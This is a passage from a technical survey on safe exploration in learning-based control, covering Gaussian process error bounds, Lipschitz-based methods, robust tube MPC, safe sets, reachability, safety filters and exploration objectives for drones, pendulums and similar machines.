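The Gaussian process guarantee requires the designer to know B in advance. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue that nobody knows B in practice. They studied SafeOpt, a safe Bayesian optimisation algorithm that uses the same kind of band to decide which settings are safe to try. There are many exact expressions for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) makes the same objection for control.

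According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they know of has used a rule of thumb instead of the formula, often a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. Their list includes a 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues. The formula gives much larger values. With B = 10, twelve state components and δ = 0.01, it gives a multiplier of 13.8 before the first measurement.

To test how often the shortcut fails, the researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With a multiplier of 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average, so the band must have almost always worked for some functions and almost always failed for others. The measurements covered only a quarter of the interval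 on which they checked the band. That makes the test hard, but an exploring controller also has to rely on its band where it has no data.

They then ran SafeOpt itself, again 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. They set δ to 0.01 wherever they used the formula.

| How SafeOpt set its band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
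|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

In the second row, the failure rate for the worst function is 13 times the permitted rate. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, so this result does not meet the requirement, even though fewer than 1 per cent of runs were unsafe on average.

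The last two rows show why a designer cannot simply choose a very large B. SafeOpt could not start in almost a third of runs with the correct B, and in more than two thirds when B was doubled. These runs used artificial functions of one variable, so the percentages will not carry over to a drone, but the dependence on B will, because Prajapat and colleagues also assume a known B for each component of the dynamics.

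The kernel raises a similar problem. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even a kernel of the right type can exclude the true function if its length scale is wrong. Engineers often adjust the length scale as data arrive, but theoretical guarantees for this are emerging only slowly.

### Bounding the slope instead

The solution that Fiedler and colleagues propose, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. Suppose safety requires a function to stay above a limit h, and a trial at one setting gives the measurement y. If E bounds the noise and L is a Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how fast the function can change, then a setting at distance r is safe whenever

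y − E − L·r ≥ h

If E and L are right, the settings LoSBO treats as safe are certain to be safe. The Gaussian process only chooses among them, so a bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. In the same experiments, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018 per cent of its runs failed to start. Unlike SafeOpt, it has no proof that exploration will eventually cover everything it can safely reach.

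However, the researchers calculated L from the test functions themselves and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do with a real machine. They argue that engineers can judge a maximum rate of change better than an RKHS norm, which seems right for a quantity such as drag. But a limit on the rate of change gives weak predictions far from the data. Suppose a drone's deceleration from drag changes by at most 0.6 m/s² for each extra metre per second. If its deceleration at 2 m/s is known exactly, its deceleration at 4 m/s can be predicted only to within 1.2 m/s². Faessler and colleagues measured a total deceleration from drag of about 2.2 m/s² at that speed.

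Baumann and colleagues also assume a known L, which they call more intuitive than B. Their method, CoLSafe, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of measurements within a chosen distance λ. The error bound has the form L·λ plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. A smaller λ reduces the first term but leaves fewer measurements to average. The computation CoLSafe needs grows more slowly than the amount of data, and they demonstrated it on a seven-joint robot arm.

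Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that Lipschitz constants and noise bounds are unknown too, and that the Lipschitz constant L is about as hard to estimate as the RKHS norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues partly agree, and warn against estimating L during a safety-critical task because the measurements would already have to be safe.

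### Estimating B from data

Tokmak and colleagues try to estimate B instead of guessing it. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, sorts them by norm, and sets B to a value near the top of the list. This value is chosen so that, with 99 per cent confidence, B is large enough with probability at least 90 per cent. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. *PACSBO* (2024) had already estimated B from data, but without a proof that the resulting algorithm was safe.

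The new method underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 test functions, or 1 per cent, when 10 per cent was permitted. It also tuned two settings of a real pendulum controller in 30 trials, all safe. But the probability statement depends on the assumption that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior on the unknown function. The test was a weak check of this assumption, because the researchers had also built the 200 functions from random combinations of kernels. Instead of guessing B, the designer now has to guess what kind of function is likely to occur.

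In 2026, Wenzel and colleagues, including Tokmak and Fiedler, took a different approach. A computer can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through a set of exact measurements, and the true function's norm can't be smaller. Finite data give no upper limit, because the true function might oscillate between the measured points. But as the points get denser, the calculated norm rises towards the true one at a rate that depends on how smooth the function is. The researchers fit a curve to this rise and extrapolate to estimate the true norm.

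The estimates are very close to the true norms. For sin(2πx) under the middle kernel, the true norm is 21.192. One algorithm estimated 21.190, and a second, designed to give an upper bound, returned 21.288. The paper states that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound in these tests, but its table contains one slight exception, 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. This is consistent with the researchers' description of the algorithms as partly heuristic.

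This approach needs exact measurements, taken safely, on a dense grid of up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. That suits the paper's control example, which replaces a slow controller with a fast approximation, because engineers can evaluate the slow controller anywhere on a computer. But a drone with unknown dynamics has only noisy measurements from places it could safely reach, and it would have little left to explore if it could sample the whole region safely and exactly.

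Every method in this dispute requires the designer to make an assumption before the first risky experiment. A possible reason to prefer one assumption over another is that engineers can check it. They can compare a noise bound or a maximum rate of change with data sheets and earlier flights, but they have no such reference for B.

### Signs that the model set is wrong

An empty parameter set proves that at least one assumption is false. For example, the drag coefficient that Faessler and colleagues measured rises with speed, from 0.425 at 2.8 m/s to 0.544 at 4 m/s. Suppose a controller uses a model with a constant coefficient and an error bound of 0.1 m/s² on measured deceleration. If the decelerations it measures at the two speeds match these coefficients exactly, the measurement at 2.8 m/s allows coefficients from 0.389 to 0.461 and the one at 4 m/s allows 0.519 to 0.569. No value lies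 in both ranges, so the drag model or the error bound must be wrong, but the measurements don't show which.

With an assumed accuracy of 0.2 m/s², the two intervals overlap only between 0.494 and 0.496. The controller would then treat the coefficient as almost exactly known, even though that value would be wrong at both speeds. A set that suddenly becomes very small is therefore almost as suspect as an empty one.

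For a Gaussian process, the controller can check whether each new measurement lies within the band computed beforehand, widened by the noise bound. If all the assumptions hold and δ is 0.01, the probability of ever seeing a measurement outside the band is at most 1 per cent, so a single one is good reason to stop exploring. For an ensemble recalibrated to 95 per cent, the controller must instead count the measurements that fall outside. Among 200 independent measurements, about 10 should do so, and 20 would be hard to attribute to chance. Measurements taken 50 times a second are not independent, however, so a short burst of misses is weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

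The calculated norm is another check on B. If fitting exact measurements takes a norm of at least 4.5, then B = 4 is too small. Wenzel and colleagues add that if the norm grows without limit as the points get denser, the function does not belong to the kernel's space. With noisy data, a curve forced through every point will look rough even when the true function is smooth, so the check needs a method that allows for noise.

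All these checks depend on where the system has already been, so a drone that has only flown slowly could pass them all with a wrong model of fast flight. When a check fails, switching to the backup policy may not be enough, because that policy has usually been proven safe only for the models in the set. Designers can reduce this risk by verifying the backup policy for a wider set of models than they use for planning.

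## Keeping the system within its constraints for every model in the set

A controller that holds a set of models has to check each plan against all of them before acting on it. For the slider on its rail, checking the weakest and strongest motors was enough. A Gaussian process model set contains infinitely many functions, so the controller instead computes, for each step of the plan, a region that contains the state whichever model is true. Control engineers call this sequence of regions a tube. The plan passes if the whole tube satisfies the constraints and ends inside the safe set.

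### How a tube grows

The first step starts from a known state, so the first region is only as wide as the confidence width plus the noise. The second step starts from a region instead of a point. It carries the first error forward and adds a new one. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states by at most L. After h steps, the error is at most

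ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

Over 20 steps, this comes to 8.8·ε if L is 0.9, 20·ε if L is 1, and 57·ε if L is 1.1.

Feedback lowers L. Suppose the slider's controller plans a central path assuming b = 1, with a push of 0.2 at every step. The true b may differ from 1 by up to 0.5, which shifts the slider by up to 0.1 per push, and noise can add another 0.1. If the inputs are fixed in advance, these errors accumulate. The controller can instead subtract the slider's current deviation e from each planned push. Each step then multiplies e by 1 − b, which at least halves its size, and adds at most 0.2 of new error.

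| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation, fixed inputs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Largest deviation, with feedback | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.39 |

With fixed inputs, the tube is as wide as the whole rail after five steps, but feedback keeps the deviation within 0.4. The slider therefore stays on the rail as long as the central path stays between −0.6 and 0.6. Replacing the real limits with these narrower ones is called constraint tightening. It lets the planner optimise a single path while the margin keeps all the others within the real limits. The corrections also use some of the input range, since a planned push of 0.2 can become an actual input of 0.6.

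### Ellipsoids

An early algorithm of this kind for Gaussian process models is SafeMPC, which Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, built around ellipsoids. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q contains every x for which (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1. To predict the next one, the algorithm linearises the known physics around the centre. If A and B are the resulting matrices and K is the feedback gain, the shape matrix becomes

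(A + B·K) · Q · (A + B·K)ᵀ

A well-chosen K makes this ellipsoid smaller than the last. The algorithm then adds a bound on everything the linear prediction leaves out. For each component of the state, that bound is

β·s + L_g·l + L_∇·l²/2

Here β·s is half the confidence width at the centre, and l is the largest distance from the centre to any state-input pair in the region. L_g limits how fast the unknown part of the dynamics can change, and L_∇ limits how fast the slope of the known part can change. These bounds form a box, which the algorithm encloses in a second ellipsoid. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the algorithm encloses the sum in a third. Each enclosure includes some states that the system could never reach.

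In return, the constraint check is simple. An ellipsoid satisfies a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b exactly when

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

The square root is the amount of tightening, and it depends on the planned path. The margin is smaller for a path through well-explored states than for one through unfamiliar states, so the planner can pass closer to a limit by choosing a path with less uncertainty.

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum, a half-metre rod that a motor had to balance upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor was too weak to stop the rod from falling. The prior model had too small a mass and no friction, and the Gaussian process started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. In one test, the researchers could put the pendulum in any state from which the algorithm had verified a way back. They collected 300 measurements for each planning horizon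 from one to five steps. With a horizon of one, the algorithm barely left the safe set and soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four gave the most information. At five, the last ellipsoid was so large that exploration became too cautious, especially at the start, when the model was poor.

A second test ran for 200 steps without resets, and a horizon of four again worked best. Planning an additional five-step path for gathering information improved the algorithm's performance, except at a horizon of one. This path used a rougher estimate of uncertainty and had to share only its first input with the verified return path. Planning the two paths separately is also useful outside exploration, because a car may need to plan much further ahead to take a bend well than to return safely to the middle of its lane.

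The researchers took the safe set from the pendulum's true dynamics, which a real user would not know. They also used a fixed multiplier of 2 for the confidence band, so their safety proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

### Sampling whole models

Ellipsoidal predictions allow for the worst model in the set at each step, even if a different model was the worst one a step earlier. This is a more serious problem than the ellipsoids' shape, because the real system follows the same dynamics throughout.

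Suppose the slider starts at the centre, and the controller plans to apply 0.6 and then −0.6, without feedback. For any fixed b, the two pushes cancel, and noise leaves the slider within 0.2 of the centre, inside the safe set of −0.3 to 0.3. A step-by-step prediction also allows b to be 1.5 for the first push and 0.5 for the second, which could leave the slider 0.8 from the centre. The controller would therefore reject the plan, even though it returns the slider to the safe set under every possible model.

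Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues avoid this in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) by drawing complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process. They simulate the plan under each function and place a ball around the simulated state at each step. The radius after h steps follows the growth formula above, but ε now covers only the noise and the small gap between the true dynamics and the nearest sampled function. The predicted region at each step is the union of that step's balls.

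This works only if at least one sample is close to the true dynamics everywhere. If a single sample is close enough with probability p, the method needs

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

samples for a failure probability of at most δ. With δ = 0.01, that is 528 samples if p is one in a hundred and about 5.3 million if p is one in a million. The true dynamics do not have to be a random draw from the Gaussian process, as they do in some older sampling methods. But the lower bound on p depends on B, the assumed limit on the norm of the unknown function, so the doubts about B apply here too. In their simulations, the researchers estimated part of p by counting how many samples fell near the mean.

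They compared the two kinds of prediction on a simulated car making an emergency lane change. The unknown part of the dynamics depended on heading and steering angle, and the Gaussian process used 45 noise-free measurements of it. Both methods used the same steering commands, which came from optimising the manoeuvre with the true dynamics, so the test compared only the predictions. The test covered 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, or about three seconds.

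The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grew exponentially. After 14 steps, less than a second, they were extremely conservative, and soon afterwards they became too large to compute. The researchers computed sampled regions for the whole manoeuvre, using 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. More samples made the regions tighter, and with enough samples the predicted car stayed on the track. Part of the improvement came from choosing the feedback and the measure of distance together, which reduced L to 1.0016. Over 51 steps, an error of ε grows to only about 53·ε.

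The noise in this test never exceeded one millionth, which favours sampling, because the method has to carry noise forward at each step and more samples do not reduce it. Sampling would have a smaller advantage on a drone flying in gusty wind.

### Why a safe continuation always exists

A plan that is safe for the next 20 steps could still lead to a state from which every continuation fails, which is why returnability matters. The proof that it works needs an exact definition. A region S is a safe set for a backup policy if, for every state x in S, every model f in the model set and every permitted noise value w:

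- x satisfies the state constraints, and the backup input satisfies the input constraints
- the next state, f(x, backup input) + w, is again in S

Koller and colleagues later relaxed the second condition. The state may leave S again, as long as the backup policy never breaks a constraint.

With the stricter definition, the controller always has a verified plan, provided that the model set contains the true dynamics and never grows. To prove this, suppose that at time k the controller holds a verified plan of H policies, π₀ to π_{H−1}.

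1. The controller applies π₀. The true dynamics are in the model set, so the next state is one that the check covered, and it satisfies the constraints.
2. The new measurement can remove models from the set but cannot add any. The old check therefore covers every model that remains. Under all of them, π₁ to π_{H−1} respect the constraints and bring the system into the safe set.
3. The controller adds one step of the backup policy at the end. The system is in the safe set by then, and this step keeps it there. The controller again has a verified plan of H steps.
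4. The same argument applies at every later time. It can begin because the system starts in the safe set, where H steps of the backup policy are a verified plan.

Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. The new plan does not have to perform well, since its only purpose is to guarantee that the planner has a fallback while it searches for a better plan.

When the planner follows each model separately, the second step of the proof implicitly requires the controller to discard models that the latest measurement contradicts. Take the plan of 0.6 followed by −0.6, and suppose the first push moves the slider to 0.65. A motor of strength 0.5 could not have moved it past 0.4. If the controller kept that model, the model would predict a final position between 0.25 and 0.45, which may be outside the safe set, in which case the old plan would no longer pass the check. The measurement leaves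 only values of b between 0.917 and 1.25, and under all of these the slider still ends within 0.2 of the centre. Step-by-step tubes do not require the controller to discard models, because they already allow the model to change along the way.

In the sampling method of Prajapat and colleagues, the controller predicts every sample's path again from the measured state after each step. It drops a sample if the new path differs from the old one by more than a fixed amount cᵢ at any step i. The researchers prove that a sample within ε of the true dynamics never exceeds these amounts, so the controller always keeps it. They tighten the constraints at step i by c₀ + … + cᵢ₋₁. When the plan moves forward by one step, the state that was i + 1 steps away is now i steps away, and its constraint margin falls by cᵢ. The remaining paths can have moved by at most cᵢ at that state, so the old plan still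 satisfies the tightened constraints.

The paper tests the full controller on a simulated pendulum, with 36 initial measurements and a permitted failure probability of 0.1 per cent. It calculates that 70 samples were enough. The controller brought the pendulum upright without exceeding its angular velocity limit. The paper shows one such run, which illustrates the guarantee but gives little evidence of how often the method would fail.

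SafeMPC has a weaker version of the property. Koller and colleagues cannot show that their optimisation problem has a solution at every step without further assumptions, for instance about the backup policy, but safety does not require a solution at every step. If the solver finds no plan, SafeMPC carries out the next step of the last verified plan, adds the backup policy to the end of that plan, and runs the solver again one step later.

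### Finding a safe set

The proof assumes a safe set is given, but for many machines finding one is the hardest part of the design. Designers usually look near an equilibrium, a state where the system can rest, such as a drone's hover. They choose a linear controller u = K·x, with x measured from the equilibrium, and look for a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is smallest at the equilibrium and decreases at every step. If V decreases everywhere on and inside the contour V(x) = c, a state that starts within that contour stays within it.

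Because the dynamics are uncertain, the same P has to work for every model. For linearised models with matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ, the condition is that

(Aᵢ + Bᵢ·K)ᵀ · P · (Aᵢ + Bᵢ·K) − P

be negative definite for every i, which means that V falls from any state other than the equilibrium. If each model had its own bowl, a contour that held the state under one model might let it escape under another. Standard software can search for P and K together. The designer then picks a contour small enough to respect the constraints and to keep the linearisation accurate.

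For the slider, V = x² and u = −x satisfy the condition. Noise sets a minimum size for the region. By the earlier bound, a slider at distance r from the centre will next be at a distance of at most 0.5·r + 0.1. This bound is no larger than r only if r is at least 0.2. A smaller interval around the centre cannot be a safe set under this controller.

For their pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues sampled 100 models of the dynamics around the upright position and found one quadratic function and one linear controller that satisfied the condition for all of them. Some other model in the set could still fail the condition, so a cautious designer would leave a margin.

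As the model set shrinks, the designer can repeat the calculation and may find a larger safe set. In the online learning method described earlier, Prajapat and colleagues require each new safe set to contain the old one. Otherwise, a plan that ended in the old safe set might end outside the new one, and the proof would no longer hold.

### Lyapunov regions, reachability and barriers

The methods so far plan a return to a small safe set. An alternative is to compute a large safe region directly and leave the controller unrestricted inside it.

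Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, enlarge a region of attraction, which is a region from which the current policy always brings the system back to its target. They check the decrease of a Lyapunov function v at every point of a grid:

v(μ(x, u)) + L_v·β·s(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δ·τ

The left side is the highest value v could have after one step, given the mean prediction μ and the uncertainty s. L_v limits how fast v can change. On the right, τ is the grid spacing, and L_Δ·τ allows for the states between grid points. If the condition holds at every grid point inside a contour of v, the region inside that contour is safe with high probability. The algorithm then takes measurements at points in the region where it is uncertain, and changes the policy to make the region larger. In simulation, it improved a neural network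 policy for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

The drawback of this check is that it needs a grid. A finer grid makes the check less conservative, but with many state variables it soon becomes as impractical as it was for the Bellman equation. The analysis also assumes that the measurements are noisy but the system itself is not. Finally, someone has to supply v, although Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the value function from reinforcement learning can serve if the cost is positive everywhere except at the target.

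Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does not need a Lyapunov function. Fisac and colleagues used it in the 2017 safety framework that protected a quadrotor with an untrained controller. In discrete time, the central equation is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over f and w of V(next x) }

Here l(x) is the distance to the nearest limit, negative beyond it. V(x) is therefore the closest the system will ever come to breaking a constraint under the best control and the worst-case dynamics and noise. The safe region is all states where V is not negative. A learner may choose any input inside this region, but at its edge the safety controller must take over and apply the input that maximises V.

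The largest possible safe region for the assumed uncertainty contains every state from which a controller can keep the system within its constraints for every model in the set. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at speed v and can brake at 4 m/s². If the controller does not rely on drag, the edge of the region is v²/8 from the wall, or 2 metres at 4 m/s. An unknown push of up to 1 m/s² towards the wall moves the edge out to 2.67 metres. By contrast, a safe set around hover would exclude nearly all fast flight, even far from the wall.

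Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to solve the equation on a grid over the whole state space. In continuous time, the equation is a partial differential equation, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the guarantee then depends on an approximate solution. The method is therefore most practical when a few variables describe the danger, such as height and vertical speed.

A control barrier function moves that work from the computer to the designer. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At every step, the controller has to choose an input for which

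h(next x) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x)

for every model and every permitted noise value, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the system may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. This condition looks only one step ahead, so checking it takes very little computation.

It is hard to find an h for which a suitable input always exists. Distance to the wall doesn't work for the drone, because at 4 m/s and 10 centimetres from the wall it is still positive, but no input can prevent a crash. Distance minus v²/8 works if drag can only help the drone brake, but this is the answer that reachability analysis had to compute. An unknown push towards the wall would require a different h.

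### Safety filters

A predictive safety filter computes its safe region only where it needs it. A learning algorithm proposes an input u_L, and the filter looks for a plan that is as close as possible to it at the first step:

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖ subject to the tightened constraints, with the last state in the safe set

If the proposed input can begin a verified plan, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that can. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed this filter for nonlinear systems with learned models. When no full-length plan exists, their filter looks for one that is a step shorter than the last plan. Under their assumptions, the remaining steps of the last plan guarantee that one exists. If this goes on until no steps remain, the system has reached the safe set, and the backup policy takes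 over.

The filter does not need information about the task or how the learner works, so the proposal could even come from a human driver. The filter also restricts plans to states and inputs where the model is accurate enough, without mapping that region beforehand.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter in simulation on a pendulum with a weak motor. The pendulum had to learn to swing up from hanging straight down without going more than 5 degrees past upright, and the initial data came only from around the bottom. The learner was deliberately crude, searching at random among policies that switched the motor between two extremes, in episodes of 70 steps. With the filter, the pendulum reached upright after eight episodes without breaking a constraint, whereas the learning policy broke the constraints when run without it. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

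The proof behind the filter shows that, for any amount of tightening, the guarantee holds if the model error is small enough, but it doesn't show how small. This limits its practical use. The tightening for the pendulum was chosen by running simulations with randomly drawn parameters.

Separating safety from learning also has drawbacks. Koller and colleagues warn that a learner that doesn't account for the filter may keep pushing against the constraints, so that the system performs poorly or oscillates. Prajapat and colleagues add that a learning algorithm usually loses its performance guarantees once a filter or barrier function changes the inputs it chooses. A filter is still the easiest of these methods to add to an existing learner, which is a good reason to start with one. If the filter keeps intervening after the model has become accurate, it is probably time to plan for safety and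 performance together.

### When no plan passes the check

The most common failure is a tube that grows too large for the constraints. With the values that Wabersich and Zeilinger chose for the filter experiment, the tightening removes 38 per cent of the permitted range by the end of their 20-step horizon. At 58 steps, it would remove the whole range, so no plan could pass, whatever the pendulum was doing. The typical sign is a solver that finds plans over short horizons but reports that long ones are infeasible. Stronger feedback, more data or a shorter horizon can help.

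Shortening the horizon too much causes a different failure, in which the system cannot get far enough from the safe set to learn anything. For example, if the slider starts at the centre, the planner might choose one input and then leave the backup controller to return the slider to within 0.3 of the centre by the end of the horizon. The largest input that passes the check is then 0.13 with a horizon of one step, 0.2 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.6 with four. Only inputs above 0.2 are certain to narrow the interval for b, so with one or two steps the controller might push the slider back and forth for a long time without learning anything.

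This failure is harder to notice, because the solver finds a plan every time and the system never comes near a constraint. The signs are that the measurements cluster around the safe set and the model set stops shrinking, as with SafeMPC's one-step horizon. Koller and colleagues suggest increasing the horizon when the information gained levels off. By then the model is usually better, so the tube over a longer horizon is narrower than it would have been at the start.

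Solvers can also be too slow. In the pendulum test of the sampling method, one solver iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a server processor with a high-end graphics card, while the pendulum's time step was 15 milliseconds. A simulation can be paused while the solver runs, but a real pendulum would move on by seven steps. The test also ran only one iteration per step, whereas the method's proof assumes that the controller solves the whole problem.

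A late answer from the solver is safe as long as the controller keeps following the last verified plan and never applies a half-finished one. If the solver is late at every step, the system ends up in the safe set and stays there. Engineers should log how often the controller falls back on an old plan, because a system that does so most of the time is safe but explores very little.

None of these fallbacks helps if the model set is wrong and the state ends up somewhere that no verified plan covers. The filter's optimisation problem may then have no solution for any horizon. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem for this case, which always has a solution because it penalises violations of the state constraints instead of forbidding them. They prove that following these solutions brings the system back towards the states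 where the original filter works. The system may break constraints on the way, so the method does not restore the original guarantee.

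## Choosing which informative action to take

Safety checks usually permit many plans. From the centre of the rail, for example, the slider's controller could at first apply any input between −0.6 and 0.6. These inputs differ in cost and in how much they reveal about the motor. The exact dual control solution would weigh cost against information, but it takes too much computation for most machines, so engineers rely on simpler rules. In the formulas below, J(π) is the predicted cost of a plan π.

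### Learning from the task alone

Passive learning ignores information when it chooses a plan:

minimise J(π) over all verified plans

The controller then updates its model set with whatever measurements the plan happens to produce. This requires nothing extra, and the designer has no weight to tune. It works well when the task is demanding, as in racing, where a car brakes and corners hard on every lap and those manoeuvres reveal the tyre friction.

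It works badly when the task needs only weak pushes. Suppose the slider only has to stay near the centre under u = −x, and the true motor strength b is 1. After the first step, the slider's position equals the last noise value, so the controller never pushes harder than 0.1. A push that weak narrows the initial interval for b only if the noise exceeds half its limit.

A task can also keep the system away from the most useful measurements. *An Optimistic Approach to Cost-Aware Predictive Control* (Cao, Bloch and Coogan, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must reach a goal using little energy. It has measured a headwind at low altitude and can already compute a route through it. The wind higher up may be weaker, or even blow towards the goal, but a drone that always follows the known route that uses the least energy will not climb to measure it.

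### Adding a bonus for information

Most dual control methods subtract a reward for information from the cost. Naveed and colleagues write it as

minimise J(π) − γ · ln det(G + η·I)

The matrix G is the sum of ΦᵀWΦ along the planned path, where Φ is the known matrix that multiplies the unknown parameters and W weights the components of the state. The small number η keeps the logarithm defined, and γ is the weight on information.

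The determinant is larger for plans that inform the controller about every parameter. On the tilted rail, Φ is the pair (u, 1). Applying 0.4 twice gives a determinant of zero because it cannot separate motor strength from tilt. Applying 0.4 and then −0.4 gives 0.64, and applying 1 and then −1 gives 4. With W = 1 and a negligible η, the planner chooses the larger pair of pushes if it adds less than γ · ln(4/0.64), or 1.83·γ, to the cost.

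The system can therefore learn while it works by solving a single optimisation problem. But γ has to be guessed, like the weight ρ in the earlier formulation. The bonus also never fades, because G covers only the path ahead, not the measurements already stored.

Some tasks supply the weight themselves. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization* is an example of work on such a task: *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) considers a system that has to find and hold an unknown best operating point. If r̂ is the predicted estimate of that point and r̃ is the remaining error, the expected squared distance from the next output y to the point is

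E‖y − r̂‖² + E‖r̃‖²

When the cost is the squared distance to an unknown point, the expected cost is the sum of two terms: the squared distance to the point's estimated mean position and the remaining variance of its position. The input affects both terms, because it moves the system and also determines the next measurement. The variance term, which accounts for exploration, has a weight of exactly one. This split requires a squared-distance cost, so it does not provide a weight for learning a drone's drag.

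*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) offers another way to avoid weighting information against cost. Its controller plans the task first, then maximises a measure of information inside a tube around that plan. The designer must instead decide how much of the input range to reserve for experiments.

### Experimenting first and working afterwards

A controller can also separate the two aims in time:

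1. Maximise information over verified plans that return to the safe set.
2. Once a verified plan reaches the goal, minimise J(π).

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses this order. It is the natural choice when no plan can reach the goal under every model in the set, because there is then no verified task plan to follow while learning passively.

Cao and colleagues apply the same order to a simulated motorboat that has to cross a river with rocks and an unknown current. At every step, the controller first looks for a five-step plan that reaches the far side with high probability. If it finds none, it looks for an exploratory plan that ends back in the safe region near the starting bank. The exploration objective rewards the uncertainty s about the current and subtracts the distance to the goal multiplied by e^(−s), so distance has little effect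 where uncertainty is high. After several excursions, the boat had measured enough of the current to find a safe crossing, which it then completed.

The rule ends exploration as soon as some plan reaches the goal, even if a little more exploration would reveal a much better plan. Exploring for longer could fix this, but it would delay the task, and the first phase includes no way to identify which measurements would improve the plan.

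### Planning towards the greatest uncertainty

If a machine will perform many different tasks, it may be worth learning its dynamics everywhere. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, developed an algorithm called OPAX for this purpose. It ignores the task cost and chooses a policy for each episode to

maximise the expected sum of ln(1 + sⱼ(x, u)²/σ²) over all time steps and state components j

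Here sⱼ is the epistemic standard deviation of the model's prediction, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Half of this sum is an upper limit on the information the episode can provide. With s = 1, a measurement contributes 4.6 to the sum when σ is 0.1 but 0.69 when σ is 1. If the designer lets σ vary with location, the formula also steers the drone away from noisy spots such as the air vent.

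To plan the episode, OPAX needs to predict where a policy will take the system, which depends on the unknown dynamics. It uses an optimistic model:

x(k+1) = μ(x, u) + β·s(x, u)·η(x) + noise

The planner chooses the function η along with the policy. This function has one component for each state variable, with values between −1 and 1, so the planner can in effect pick any next state inside the confidence band. If the average model predicts that a drone can't reach an unexplored speed, but some model in the band allows it, OPAX plans as if that model were true. The drone then either reaches the new speed or fails to, which is evidence against the optimistic prediction.

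Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian process models with common smooth kernels and a known bound B on the norm, OPAX reduces the uncertainty to zero at every state and input the system can reach within an episode. These include states where the machine has crashed, because OPAX has no safety constraints. To add them, a designer could combine optimism about information with pessimism about safety, as Prajapat and colleagues do.

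The OPAX experiments were all in simulation. On a pendulum, OPAX reduced uncertainty faster than random inputs did. But planning with the average model worked about as well as OPAX when the model was a Gaussian process, and only slightly worse when it was an ensemble of neural networks. On a robot arm with four blocks (58 state variables), OPAX matched the best of the other exploration methods at picking up, throwing and flipping blocks. These results support directed exploration, but show only a small advantage for optimism.

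OPAX performed about as well as H-UCRL, an algorithm that explores for one task, on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for, and much better on new ones. A designer with a single task can therefore leave much of the state space unexplored, but one who expects new tasks has a reason to do the extra exploration a general model needs.

### Letting the planner choose its confidence

For the drone in the unknown wind, Cao and colleagues use optimism to look for a cheaper route. A Gaussian process predicts the wind at each altitude with mean μ and standard deviation s. The pessimistic controller plans for every wind in a wide band around μ. The optimistic controller chooses the band as well as the plan:

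minimise J(π) over the plan π and the multipliers β₁ and β₂

subject to reaching the goal for every wind between μ − β₁·s and μ + β₂·s, where this band contains the true wind with probability at least p

For a normal distribution, a symmetric band with p = 0.99 extends 2.58 standard deviations to each side, but one with p = 0.2 extends only 0.25. The narrower band lets the planner consider a climb that might fail in an unfavorable wind. After each step, the planner measures the wind and plans again, so it can correct a poor guess.

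This rule is useful because it explores only where a lower-cost route might exist. However, its narrow band cannot support a safety guarantee, and this version of the controller has no unsafe regions to avoid. A designer could use the narrow band to predict cost and a full-width band to check safety, but Cao and colleagues did not test that combination.

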